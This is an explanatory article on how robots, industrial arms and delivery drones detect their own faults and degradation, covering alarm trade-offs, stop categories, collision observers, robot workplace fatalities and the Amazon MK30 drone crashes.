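# How robots and automated vehicles detect their own degradation, and when they stop or hand over control

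## How a machine can degrade, notice it and respond

Robots, drones and automated vehicles lose some of their abilities while they work. Dirt covers a camera, a gearbox wears, a battery runs down, or the machine enters surroundings unlike those its software was trained for. Engineers therefore equip these machines with runtime monitors, which are programs that check the machine during operation and raise an alarm when something seems wrong. They also set rules for what happens after an alarm. The subject combines fault diagnosis, an old branch of control engineering, with the psychology of alarms and newer research on when learned software becomes unreliable.

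### Fault, degradation and failure

A wheeled robot carries medicines along hospital corridors and finds its way with a laser scanner. A scratch on the scanner's window is a fault, which is a defect in a component. If the scratch cuts the distance at which the robot can detect a trolley from ten metres to four, the robot has degraded. It has lost ability but can still deliver the medicines if it drives more slowly. If it hits the trolley or gets stuck halfway with the medicines on board, it has failed, because it no longer does what its task requires. Many faults never lead to failure. A scratch on the part of the window that faces the robot's own body may not even degrade the robot.

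*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) takes its definitions from ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in cars. The standard defines a fault as an "abnormal condition that can cause an element or an item to fail", and a failure as the end of an intended behaviour once a fault takes effect. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (Orf, Ochs and colleagues, 2024) adds that a fault is a state while a failure is an event. A fault can last for hours before it causes a failure, which gives a monitor time to detect it. But according to *Robot Vitals and Robot Health* (2022), a lapse from which a robot could recover in the field can become terminal if it goes unattended for long.

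### Four kinds of degradation

A sensor fault leaves the machine with missing or false information. A scanner that stops sending data is easy to notice, but a wheel sensor stuck at a plausible speed is harder because each reading looks normal by itself.

Wear builds up slowly in motors, joints, tools and sensors, and may show up in other measurements, such as power consumption, before it noticeably affects movement. *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2023) simulated five digging robots with worn motors and tools. Up to a severity of 0.3, on a scale where zero is a freshly serviced part, the robots moved and dug almost as before, but their power consumption roughly doubled.

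Whether a robot is low on energy depends on the job it has to do. A battery at 20% may be enough for one more corridor but too little for the trip back from another wing, so the charge reading alone is not enough to tell whether the robot is in trouble. If worn motors draw double the power, the robot will run short sooner.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a learned system was trained on and those it now encounters. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime pictures. The inputs have changed, but the right answer for any given input has not. The relation between input and answer can also change. As the drone's actuators wear, a learned model of how the drone responds to commands can become dangerously inaccurate.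 Hardware wear can thus cause a distribution shift that affects the machine's decisions, and a check of the unchanged software for defects would find none.

### Detecting, locating, judging and responding

Spacecraft engineers call the usual sequence fault detection, isolation and recovery. *AI Space Cortex* (2025) describes one such scheme, proposed for the rover that a Japanese mission is to carry to the Martian moon Phobos. The rover is meant to recognise and correct faults in its own locomotion without help from the ground. How drastic the response should be depends on the fault's severity, which is assessed between isolation and recovery.

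Detection means determining whether anything is wrong. Simple monitors check whether a component still replies, whether its messages arrive at the normal rate, and whether values stay within limits. More elaborate monitors use a model of the machine to predict its sensor readings, and track the residual, the difference between the predicted and actual readings. Locating the fault is harder, as *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) notes, because the monitor must identify the faulty part and how it is malfunctioning. Errors also spread from one component to another. A false wheel speed corrupts the hospital robot's estimate of its position, which corrupts its route, so three monitors may raise alarms for one defect. For this reason, Orf and colleagues record which components depend on which, and exclude from the diagnosis those that the vehicle is not using at the time.

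A component can often diagnose itself more accurately than an outside observer can, because it has access to its internal data. Orf and colleagues warn, however, that self-diagnosis may be overconfident and suffer from the same fault as the component. For example, if the measured wheel speed is wrong, the position estimate computed from it can be wrong too, yet have a small error margin because the margin was computed from the same speed.

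Mild faults are harder to diagnose than severe ones. In simulations for *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025), every method compared found and located severe faults within 0.4 seconds. Only one method diagnosed the mild faults, by steering the robot into movements that revealed them. Such probing takes control of the machine for a while, which is less of a problem for a robot in an empty corridor than for a car in traffic.

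Orf and colleagues grade severity as OK, WARNING or ERROR. They add IGNORE for parts that do not matter at the moment and UNKNOWN for parts the monitor has no information about, so that a lack of data is not mistaken for a sign that the part is working. Severity also depends on the surroundings. Sinha and colleagues point out that a drone that fails to detect a distant bird is in less danger than one that fails to detect a nearby tree.

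The responses fall into four groups:

- The machine continues with reduced ability. The hospital robot with the scratched scanner drives at half speed.
- It switches to a fallback, a simpler behaviour or controller that takes over when the main one is no longer trustworthy, such as following the wall back to its base.
- It stops, either until the trouble has passed or until somebody comes to repair it.
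- It asks a person or hands over. In remote assistance, someone elsewhere gives advice or confirmation without steering continuously; in a handover, control itself passes to a person.

A robot can combine these responses. Rizwan, in *Enhancing robot autonomy*, tested a medicine-delivery robot with two layers: a fast safety monitor that slows, stops or backs the robot away from a hazard, and a slower planner that looks for another way to finish the job. At one of four hazards, the planner found no alternative, so the robot stayed safe but did not complete its delivery. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of learned controllers for factories, also ranks safety above completing the task, and recommends that robots move to a safe state when confidence is low as well as when there is a critical fault.

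### When a stop is safe

Sinha and colleagues observe that a robot must always choose some action, even when its monitor reports that its software can't handle the situation. Stopping is one of those actions, and it has its own consequences. The hospital robot with its wheels locked is only an obstacle. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and one that lands at once may come down on a busy road. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway exposes its passengers to the traffic behind.

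Engineers describe this difference with the terms fail-safe and fail-operational. Stolte and colleagues found that the literature used them inconsistently and proposed definitions based on a safe state, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. A fail-safe system gives up its function and moves to a defined condition that keeps it in a safe state. A fail-operational system stays safe and keeps working at its full specified performance. A fail-degraded system stays safe but works below that performance, like a car engine in limp-home mode. A system that cannot maintain a safe state is fail-unsafe.

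Each label applies to a particular combination of faults and a particular level of the machine. Stolte and colleagues illustrate this with an electronic steering system in which two motors, A and B, turn the same steering rack. When motor A develops a fault, its protection removes all its torque. Motor A is therefore fail-safe, but only because motor B can still steer. If motor B alone can supply the torque that the design requires, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B supplies less, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded.

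For self-driving cars, *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that fail-safe shutdown is insufficient, partly because a stopped robotaxi disrupts surrounding traffic. The paper uses "fail-operational" more loosely, to include driving on with reduced performance. An automated vehicle that cannot continue its trip should reach a stable stopped state called the minimal risk condition, but even this state is not necessarily safe in the sense used by Stolte and colleagues.

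An automated system's operational design domain is the range of conditions it was built for, such as roads, speeds, weather and time of day. A car that switches off automatic lane changes in heavy traffic is keeping to its domain. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems reacting correctly or failing in a predictable way. At the strictest level of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, a protective function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. ISO 26262 is the version of that standard for cars. A vision system can misread falling snow without having a fault, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such design limits.

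### How monitors err

A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing relevant is wrong. A missed detection occurs when there is a relevant problem but no alarm, or the alarm comes too late to act on. The detection delay is the time between the start of the problem and the alarm. A more sensitive threshold catches more problems, and catches them sooner, but also produces more false alarms.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many failures a monitor catches, how often it raises false alarms, and how quickly it responds. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports all three for monitors of robot policies, the learned programs that turn what a robot senses into its next movements. In one comparison, a monitor caught 99% of failures, raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts, and sounded a median of 10 steps after the failure began.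 The figures for the other monitor were 95%, 6% and 25 steps. On a stove task in which a human operator broke off failing attempts, the best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts, but this is too few attempts to estimate either rate precisely.

Many monitors rely on the machine's own confidence, which is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the machine is right. When a calibrated robot reports 90% confidence that a corridor is clear, the corridor is clear nine times in ten. Sinha and colleagues stress that calibration is hard to preserve under distribution shift, and that image classifiers are often confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs. Confidence is therefore least reliable in the situations where monitoring is most needed. Conformal prediction, a method that sets alarm thresholds from held-out examples, guarantees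 a long-run error rate only if new cases resemble those examples.

### When a stop is worth its cost

Suppose that the confidence is sound and the robot knows its probability of failure. It should stop when

probability of failure × harm that stopping would avert > cost of stopping.

The robot should stop when the probability of a collision exceeds the harm done by stopping divided by the harm that stopping would prevent. If a stop takes ten minutes of a nurse's time, and the collision it could prevent would do a thousand times as much harm, the threshold is one in a thousand. The harm done by stopping includes any danger the stop creates, so the threshold is higher for the car on the motorway than for the same car in a car park. Harm that has already happened doesn't count towards the harm prevented. Once the medicines are on the floor, stopping prevents almost no further harm, however certain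 the fault is.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked out what this kind of reckoning means for alarms on two learned robot policies. They saved the state of a simulated robot arm at intervals, then restored each state and tried different responses from it, 128,340 times in all. For the response of stopping and starting again, they derived the highest false-alarm rate at which acting on alarms still pays:

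f* = [r / (1 − r)] × [d × c × (T − t)] / (Δ + N)

Here r is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of those failures that set off the alarm, and c is the cost of one step. A failed attempt runs to step T if nobody intervenes, and the alarm comes at step t on average, so stopping saves an average of T − t steps. The denominator is the cost of a false alarm. In it, Δ is the cost of restarting minus the cost of the steps the interrupted attempt would still have taken, and N is the expected cost of completing the task on a fresh attempt.

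In one test, a robot arm failed in 13.7% of attempts. A monitor that sounded an alarm when the arm had made no progress for a while caught 88% of these failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. With that detection rate and delay, the formula shows that acting on alarms is worthwhile only if false alarms occur in at most 1.01% of successful attempts. The monitor produced them in 7.25%, so ignoring every alarm would have been better. Even if a detector had caught every failure at the first step, the limit would have been only 2.0 to 3.3%.

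These limits are so tight because every failure in the experiment was a timeout, so stopping early saved only time. When a failure could break equipment or injure someone, stopping early can prevent much more harm, so a higher rate of false alarms is tolerable. The available response also matters. Only 14 of one policy's 66 failures contained a moment from which carrying on still had a reasonable chance of success, compared with 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery movement. Having alarms trigger that movement instead of a restart reduced the extra penalty by a factor of between 3 and 13, but Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues still could not show that any monitor was better than doing nothing in their two main test conditions.

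### Why most alarms are false

Failures in a working machine are rare, so most alarms can be false even when the monitor is good. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of failures and gives false alarms in 1% of the minutes without a failure, on a machine that fails in one minute of 10,000. A million minutes contain 100 failures, of which the monitor catches 95. The other 999,900 minutes produce 9,999 false alarms, so only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real. If the machine runs day and night, it has about 14 false alarms a day and one failure a week.

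Catching every failure would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 0.99%. Cutting false alarms to one minute in 10,000 would raise it to nearly half. Common test scores don't show how few alarms are real. Balanced accuracy, one of the measures in *ReAP* (2026), averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes that trigger no alarm. The monitor in the example would score 97%.

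Its alarms are still informative, since the probability of failure is about one in 106 after an alarm, compared with one in 10,000 before it. By the stopping rule, a stop is then justified if the loss it would prevent in a real failure is more than 106 times the loss it causes. An automatic slowdown of a few seconds may well meet that condition, but calling out a technician 14 times a day probably does not.

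People who receive such alarms learn that they are seldom true. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) explains that collisions are so rare that most collision warnings in cars are false, even when the detector is sensitive. Designers cause more false alarms when they set thresholds very low to avoid missing anything, which *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* finds in almost all safety-related workplaces. The usual result is the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond late or not at all.

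Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, gave 138 students alarms of which 25, 50 or 75% were true, and about 90% of the students responded roughly as often as the alarms were right. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used a simulated chemical plant. When only 10% of alarms were true and participants could not check them, they responded to about 16%. Many ignored nearly all of them, which was sensible in an experiment that penalised misses and false alarms equally but would be dangerous where a miss can kill. The share of true alarms in the worked example is lower still, at about 1%.

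Results from driving studies are less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored both high- and low-reliability warnings. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with warnings about equally often regardless of the false-alarm rate.

Letting people check an alarm against other data helped a great deal in experiments by Manzey and colleagues. Most participants checked before deciding, even when nine in ten alarms were false. When they also had another task to perform, they went back to ignoring most alarms if that many were false. Where a miss is much worse than a false alarm and nobody can check, Manzey and colleagues recommend binding orders to respond to every alarm, as airline pilots have for collision-avoidance warnings.

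## Industrial robot arms that read faults from their own motors

An industrial robot arm must measure the angle of each joint and the current in each motor to control its movements. It can use the same measurements to estimate unexpected forces, such as a person's shoulder against the forearm or extra drag in a worn gearbox. This requires a good model of the arm's mechanics but no touch-sensitive skin. More than 4.6 million industrial robots were in operation in 2024, according to *Advanced Validation Methodology for KPI-Based Robotic Condition Monitoring* (Gaspari, D’Emilia and colleagues, 2026).

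### Detecting contact from momentum

A motor's torque, or turning force, can be calculated from its current. The simplest collision monitor raises an alarm when the torque exceeds a fixed limit. Lifting and accelerating take a lot of torque, so the limit has to be high, and the monitor misses light collisions. A better monitor subtracts the torque that the movement itself requires. Calculating this directly requires the joint's acceleration, which most arms do not measure. Differentiating the position readings twice would give the acceleration, but it would also amplify the noise.

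In *Robot Collisions* (2017), Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer compared the available methods for detecting collisions and found the momentum observer the best. An observer is a program that runs a model of the machine alongside it and corrects the model with measurements. The momentum observer's designers adapted it from fault diagnosis by treating a collision as if it were a fault in the arm's motors.

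For a single joint with constant inertia, the momentum p is the inertia multiplied by the speed of rotation. It changes according to

dp/dt = motor torque − gravity − friction + external torque.

The controller can calculate every term on the right except the last. It therefore predicts the momentum without the external torque and compares the prediction with the momentum it measures. For a joint that starts at rest, the residual is

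r = K × [p − ∫(motor torque − gravity − friction + r) dt].

K is the gain, in units of one per second, and sets how fast the residual responds. The r inside the integral corrects the prediction. Without it, the residual would go on growing for as long as a steady contact lasted. Differentiating both sides gives

dr/dt = K × (dp/dt − motor torque + gravity + friction − r),

and inserting the first equation leaves

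dr/dt = K × (external torque − r).

The residual therefore moves towards the external torque and settles at that value. In an arm with several joints, the inertia changes with posture and the joints disturb one another. The full calculation includes extra terms for both effects, but the last equation still holds for each joint separately.

If a constant contact torque T begins when the residual is zero, the residual grows as T × (1 − e^(−Kt)). It reaches an alarm threshold h after

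t = (1/K) × ln[T / (T − h)].

If K is 50 per second and the threshold is 10 newton metres (Nm), a contact of 20 Nm triggers the alarm after ln 2 / 50 seconds, or about 14 milliseconds. A contact of 40 Nm would trigger it after about 6 milliseconds, and one of 12 Nm after about 36 milliseconds. A steady contact of 10 Nm or less would never trigger it.

A larger gain shortens the delay but lets more noise through. In simulated impacts with a human head, Haddadin and colleagues needed a gain of at least 500 per second for almost immediate detection. On the real arm, noise, model errors and communication delays limited the gain to between 25 and 75 per second. In the example, those two limits give delays of 28 and 9 milliseconds respectively.

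They also drove an arm into the head of a crash-test dummy at 2 metres per second. The contact lasted about 10 milliseconds, and the alarm came about 5 milliseconds after it began. Part of that delay came from the arm's flexibility, which slowed the transfer of force to the sensors. In a separate test, a person blocked the moving arm with a hand, and the arm took about 200 milliseconds to stop. An arm that slowed evenly from 2 metres per second in that time would travel another 20 centimetres. Even instant detection therefore could not prevent the first blow, although it can limit how long the arm keeps pushing.

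The monitor also uses the joint alarms to locate the contact. A push on the fourth link can turn the first four joints but none further out, so the outermost joint with a residual above its threshold identifies the link. In the hand-blocking test, the residuals at joints 2 and 4 exceeded their thresholds, and the monitor correctly identified link 4. The thresholds were set at 5% of each joint's maximum torque, ranging from 9 Nm at the base to 1.75 Nm at the wrist. They caused no false alarms anywhere in the arm's workspace.

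To set a threshold, Haddadin and colleagues recommend recording the largest residual during a long period without contact and adding a small margin. This prevents most false alarms but misses light contacts, and it works only if the recorded movements cover what the arm will later do. When the researchers attached a 2.4-kilogram weight without accounting for it in the controller, the observer correctly estimated a downward force of about 23.5 newtons. The residual alone could not show whether a person was leaning on the arm or someone had entered the wrong payload.

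Researchers have since adapted the method to robots with other mechanical designs. *SafePR* (2025) applies it to parallel robots, in which several legs move one platform, and estimates the force on the platform. *A Modal-Space Formulation for Momentum Observer Contact Estimation and Effects of Uncertainty* (2025) extends it to continuum robots, which bend along their length instead of at separate joints.

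### Telling wear from contact

The observer subtracts only the friction that its model predicts, so any additional friction looks like an external torque in the residual. If gear wear adds 3 Nm of friction over a year, the residual settles at −3 Nm when the joint turns forwards and +3 Nm when it turns backwards, because friction opposes motion. An unknown weight pulls downwards whichever way the joint turns, so the sign of its residual does not depend on the direction of motion.

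The added friction in the worn joint also makes contact detection less reliable. With the threshold still at 10 Nm in either direction, an obstacle in the arm's way now triggers the alarm at 7 Nm, which makes false alarms more likely. A push along the direction of motion must exceed 13 Nm, so it is more likely to go undetected.

A high-pass filter, which removes slow changes from a signal, separates the two effects. Haddadin and colleagues obtain the fast part by dividing the residual's rate of change by K. By the last equation above, the result equals the external torque minus the residual. When a 20 Nm contact begins, this signal jumps to 20 Nm and then fades. A friction error built up over months contributes almost nothing to it. The filter would also miss the arm slowly squeezing a person, so Haddadin and colleagues suggest tracking the slow part in parallel, possibly with a smaller gain.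 Nentwich and Reinhart likewise combine anomaly and trend detection for robot gears in *A Combined Anomaly and Trend Detection System*.

The sensors determine how much friction appears in the residual. Haddadin and colleagues used arms with torque sensors behind the gearboxes, which kept most of the friction out of the contact residual. A second observer for the motor alone can then estimate that friction. In an arm that relies on motor current, the effects of friction and contact are combined in one signal.

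The effects of temperature are harder to separate from wear. *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots* (Bauer, Neher and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 50 °C difference changes the friction parameters by 40 to 60%, and that standard industrial robots have no temperature sensors in their gearboxes. Cold grease is thicker, so a healthy arm that is still cold can resemble a worn arm that has warmed up.

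Bauer and colleagues estimate the grease temperature from how much heat friction generates and how fast that heat escapes through the housing to the air. A cheap sensor on the housing corrects the estimate. On a large gearbox between about 20 and 50 °C, the mean error was 1.3 °C. If friction changed at a constant rate with temperature, this would mean a friction error of 1 to 1.6%, small enough for a monitor to detect wear that raises friction by 10%.

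Another way to remove disturbances is a fixed self-test. In the one Gaspari and colleagues describe, each joint in turn crosses its working range at constant speed, first in one direction and then in the other. Because the speed is constant and the other joints are still, the motor only has to supply torque for gravity and friction. It supplies gravity plus friction in one direction and gravity minus friction in the other, so half the difference between the two torques is the friction. Gaspari and colleagues' version relies on added vibration sensors, and they have not yet tried it on a faulty arm.

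### Two wear experiments

Moore and Sawyer (2024), in *Equipment health monitoring for industrial robotic arms*, tried to wear out an old KUKA arm. They swung its third joint back and forth through 284 degrees at full speed, day and night, for 28 weeks. After every 1,000 repetitions, the arm ran a fixed test routine at three speeds, which produced 3,621 recordings. Around week 14, oil began to drip from the joint. They left the leak alone, later drained the remaining oil, and finally drove the arm repeatedly into a steel plate. The arm made a faint grinding and clicking noise afterwards but never broke down.

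They then trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct recordings from before the leak. Recordings unlike these should be harder to reconstruct, so they treated a large error as an alarm. The monitor was 98.52% accurate at telling recordings made before the leak appeared from those made after. It needed no examples of faults for training, which is useful because factories have few of them.

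The figure is less impressive than it seems, partly because eight of the nine measurements came from vibration sensors that Moore and Sawyer had added. The result is therefore weak evidence for what motor current alone can detect. They also chose the measurements and the alarm threshold by trial and error, with access to the faulty recordings, and they report only overall accuracy, not separate rates for false alarms and missed detections.

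The test also used only one arm, and every recording with a leak came later than every recording without one. Other models could estimate from the signals how long the test had been running, with a typical error of about 31 hours. The monitor may therefore have responded partly to gradual changes unrelated to the oil. Moore and Sawyer also had to exclude recordings from a cool joint, because temperature changed several of the measurements.

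In *Fault Diagnosis of Harmonic Reducers Used in Industrial Collaborative Robots*, Ayankoso, Han and colleagues identified gear faults from motor current alone. They studied harmonic reducers, compact gears with a flexible toothed cup, on a test bench. They injected diamond grinding paste between the teeth to imitate wear. They also damaged a bearing and broke a tooth, and recorded each condition for three minutes at each combination of three speeds and two loads. After they split the current signal into frequency bands, a standard classifier correctly identified the condition in all 468 one-second test segments. Neural networks given the raw current got more than 40% of them wrong.

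The training segments came from the first two minutes of each recording and the test segments from the third, so the classifier was never tested on a second worn gear, or on the same gear on another day. The results also depended on the method. The weakest combination of signal processing and classifier labelled 30 of 117 healthy segments as a broken tooth, a false-alarm rate too high for factory use.

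### Combining indicators into a health score

No single measurement covers friction, vibration, temperature and accuracy, so engineers often combine several into a score. *Robot Vitals and Robot Health* borrows the idea from hospitals, where staff combine pulse, temperature and blood pressure into a measure of how ill a patient is. The method was developed for a wheeled robot and uses five indicators:

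- how fast the robot approaches its goal
- how strongly it jolts
- how fast two estimates of its position drift apart
- whether it has stopped or is moving too fast
- how noisy its laser scanner is

A separate curve converts each indicator into a probability that the robot is in difficulty. On the fourth indicator, this probability is about 10% after the robot has stood still for one second and about 90% after four seconds. The method adds the five probabilities, scales the sum to give an overall probability P, and calculates health by summing P × log P over time. Lower values are meant to indicate worse health.

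In simulation, the robot tended to take longer to finish its task when its average health was lower. The rank correlation was −0.93, where −1 would mean that lower health always went with a longer time. On a real robot, the correlation was −0.77. Both correlations are strong, but the tests were short drives over rough or high-friction ground with added laser noise, and none included worn parts.

If P is a plain average of the five indicators, the formula also gives a robot in the worst possible state the same score as a perfect one, because P × log P is zero both when P is 0 and when P is 1. The score is lowest when P is about 0.37, so health falls as the first two indicators go from normal to fully abnormal, then rises as the third, fourth and fifth follow. Using P itself as the score would avoid this. *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover* (2024) also uses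 separate indicators and defines four for a rover, each running from 0 for normal to 1 for abnormal.

For an arm, the indicators could be the friction from a self-test, the slowly changing part of the residual and the gearbox temperature. Kim, Park and colleagues explain in *Physics-Aided RUL Prediction of Pick-and-Place Robotic Arm Using Dynamic Simulation* why a score should not simply measure the distance from average healthy behaviour. A pick-and-place arm accelerates, travels at constant speed, slows down and waits, so its healthy readings form several clusters, and the average can fall in the empty space between them.

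Kim and colleagues fit a statistical model with several clusters and score each new reading by how improbable it is under that model. They class a performance loss of up to 5% as healthy and one of 30% or more as failure. In their simulated joint, the score rose as they increased bearing friction and shaft misalignment. They had no worn-out joints to test, so the score cannot yet predict when a real one will fail.

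### Stopping, and checking that the arm can stop

Once a monitor has raised an alarm, the arm can stop in three ways, which the machinery standard IEC 60204-1 numbers as stop categories.

| Stop category | What happens | What the stop depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors is cut at once | The brakes |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm, then power is cut | The motors and their control, then the brakes |
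| 2 | The motors slow the arm and stay powered | The motors and their control throughout |

A category 2 stop allows the quickest restart and suits a brief interruption. A category 1 stop usually keeps the arm on its planned path while it slows. Both depend on working motors and position sensors, so if the alarm concerns one of these, cutting power at once may be the only reliable way to stop. An arm bolted to the floor can lose power without collapsing because its brakes hold it up, whereas a legged robot would fall. However, Haddadin and colleagues point out that a stationary arm may block or trap the person it has touched, and they list moving back and yielding to pressure as alternatives.

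The controller itself can also develop a fault, so safety controllers commonly use two channels that check the relevant signals separately and can each stop the arm. The arm stops if their results differ, even though the comparison doesn't show which channel is wrong. If both channels read the same position sensor, a fault in that sensor affects both, so the design must also account for sensor faults.

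ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, sets the requirements for such functions. Its 2011 edition generally required performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and a structure in which no single fault disables the protection. The 2025 edition states the requirements for each function. It also adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety, and incorporates ISO's previously separate guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. Part 1 applies to the robot and Part 2 to the complete installation, including fences, tools and the layout of the cell. A momentum observer in the ordinary control software may protect the machine, but an installer can rely on it to protect people only if it meets the required performance level.

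Brakes need a separate check. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm and the brakes only hold it afterwards, so a worn brake can go unnoticed for months, until a power cut or a category 0 stop makes the arm depend on it. The momentum observer doesn't detect the wear either, because the brakes are open whenever the arm moves. In a brake test, the robot closes the brake, drives the motor against it with a known torque, and checks whether the joint slips.

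Stopping time also determines where safety equipment must stand. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. If an arm's stopping time rises from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, a light curtain that stops the arm when someone walks through it must stand 16 centimetres further away, even if the curtain itself still works perfectly.

According to Universal Robots' *Testing Stopping Performance*, part of the manual for the UR15 arm, users should test periodically whether the arm has become slower to stop. If it has, they may need to change the safeguards or even the installation. The manual requires no such test if the installation's protection relies on the arm's own safety functions for stopping time or distance, because "the robot does continuous monitoring."

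### What causes deaths and injuries

Such monitoring could reduce the danger that robots pose to workers. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths from the government's census of fatal work injuries, or about 1.6 a year. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of them. In most cases a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) counts 54 accidents with stationary robots from 2015 to 2022, using the severe injury reports that employers must file with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). These accidents caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso.

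These totals do not separate accidents caused by robot faults from other accidents, so they cannot show what share better self-monitoring would have prevented. OSHA's technical manual cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many accidents happened during programming, testing, setup or repair rather than normal operation. During such work, a person is within reach of an arm that may be working as designed, which suggests that better self-monitoring would often have made no difference.

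In 2016, a robot killed a 20-year-old worker at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Alabama. According to OSHA, an assembly line had stopped, and the worker and three colleagues entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed the worker. A better detector would not have helped, because the fault had already been detected and the line had stopped. OSHA found that the company had failed to use the procedures that keep machinery from starting during servicing.

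In November 2023, an arm that lifted boxes of peppers at a plant in South Korea seized a technician who was checking its sensor and crushed him to death. According to Korean press reports, problems with the sensor had already delayed a test run, and police suspected the robot had mistaken the man for a box. A sensor fault may have contributed to his death, but here too people knew of the problem, and the technician was there because of it.

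Both people were within the arm's reach because of a sensor problem that others had already noticed. False alarms add to this danger if somebody enters the cell to check each one. The main protection then is to cut the robot's power and lock the switch so that nobody can restart the arm while a person is inside.

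## Delivery drones with a faulty height reading or a low battery

Unlike a factory arm, a drone falls if it loses power, so its software needs good evidence that the drone has landed before shutting off the motors. On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones cut their motors high above the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The MK30 takes off vertically on six propellers and then cruises like an aeroplane. It weighs up to 83 pounds (38 kilograms), including at most 5 pounds of cargo (DroneXL, 2026).

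### Two crashes within four minutes

Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says the first drone had dropped its package and returned to its landing pad when it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres) and fell. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). Without air resistance, a fall from 66 metres takes 3.7 seconds and ends at about 130 kilometres per hour.

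DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as saying that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down". The software then shut down the motors, as it would after a normal landing. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record for one of the crashes, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". That finding doesn't mention rain or the type of sensor.

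Both details come from Bloomberg, which reviewed NTSB documents. It reported that the false readings came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. DroneDJ adds that the update had made the sensors more sensitive, which could plausibly cause such an error. A pulse sent from 66 metres takes 440 billionths of a second to reach the ground and return, while a reflection from a raindrop half a metre away arrives after about 3 billionths. Software that accepts weaker reflections is more likely to treat the raindrop as the ground.

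Bloomberg reported light rain that day, but the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The record copied by RecallCheck lists visual flying conditions, which are possible in light rain. The evidence for the faulty update is therefore much stronger than the evidence for rain as the trigger.

Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath, called squat switches, which the ground pushed in on landing. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the MK27's software registered a landing when two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) indicated one. Amazon's engineers left the switches off the MK30. If that source is right, a false lidar reading in mid-air would not have been enough for the MK27 to register a landing, because both switches would have been open.

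Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called Bloomberg's report "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented a past accident. She said Amazon had found other ways to do the switches' job, and that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than earlier models. The company now combines several sensor inputs so that one false lidar reading cannot cause an accident, but Kudrna declined to explain how.

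### Comparing sensors and checking the physics

The simplest form of redundancy is a second sensor that measures the same quantity. A barometer can estimate height from air pressure, which drops by about 0.12 hectopascals per metre near the ground, or about 8 hectopascals over 66 metres. Gusts and weather can shift this estimate by a few metres, so a monitor might raise an alarm only when the barometer and lidar differ by more than 10 metres. A lidar reading of zero at 66 metres would easily trigger the alarm. The monitor would not detect the same error at 2 metres, but a drone falling from that height would hit the ground at only about 23 kilometres per hour.

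A disagreement between sensors does not show which one is wrong, as with the two channels of a factory arm's safety controller. The arm can stop, but a landing drone should keep its motors running while it checks for more evidence. Waiting two seconds at 600 watts uses a third of a watt-hour, a minor loss compared with the harm of a mistaken shutdown.

A monitor can also check whether a sensor's readings are physically possible. A drone descending at 3 metres per second needs 22 seconds to come down from 66 metres, so a height that drops to zero between two readings must be wrong. Reducing thrust slightly can show whether a drone has landed, because one still in the air begins to sink and its accelerometers detect the change. PX4, an open-source autopilot used in many drones, registers a landing only after low thrust and a lack of movement have persisted.

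The accelerometers would also reveal the mistake after a shutdown, because they read about 1 g on a drone at rest on the ground and close to zero in free fall. But propellers need time to regain speed, so a check before the shutdown is more useful than one after it.

### Voting among three sensors

When a drone has three sensors for a measurement such as height, its software can limit the effect of one faulty sensor by using the middle reading. If the sensors read 0, 64 and 66 metres, the middle reading is 64 metres, which is close to the true height, while the average is 43 metres.

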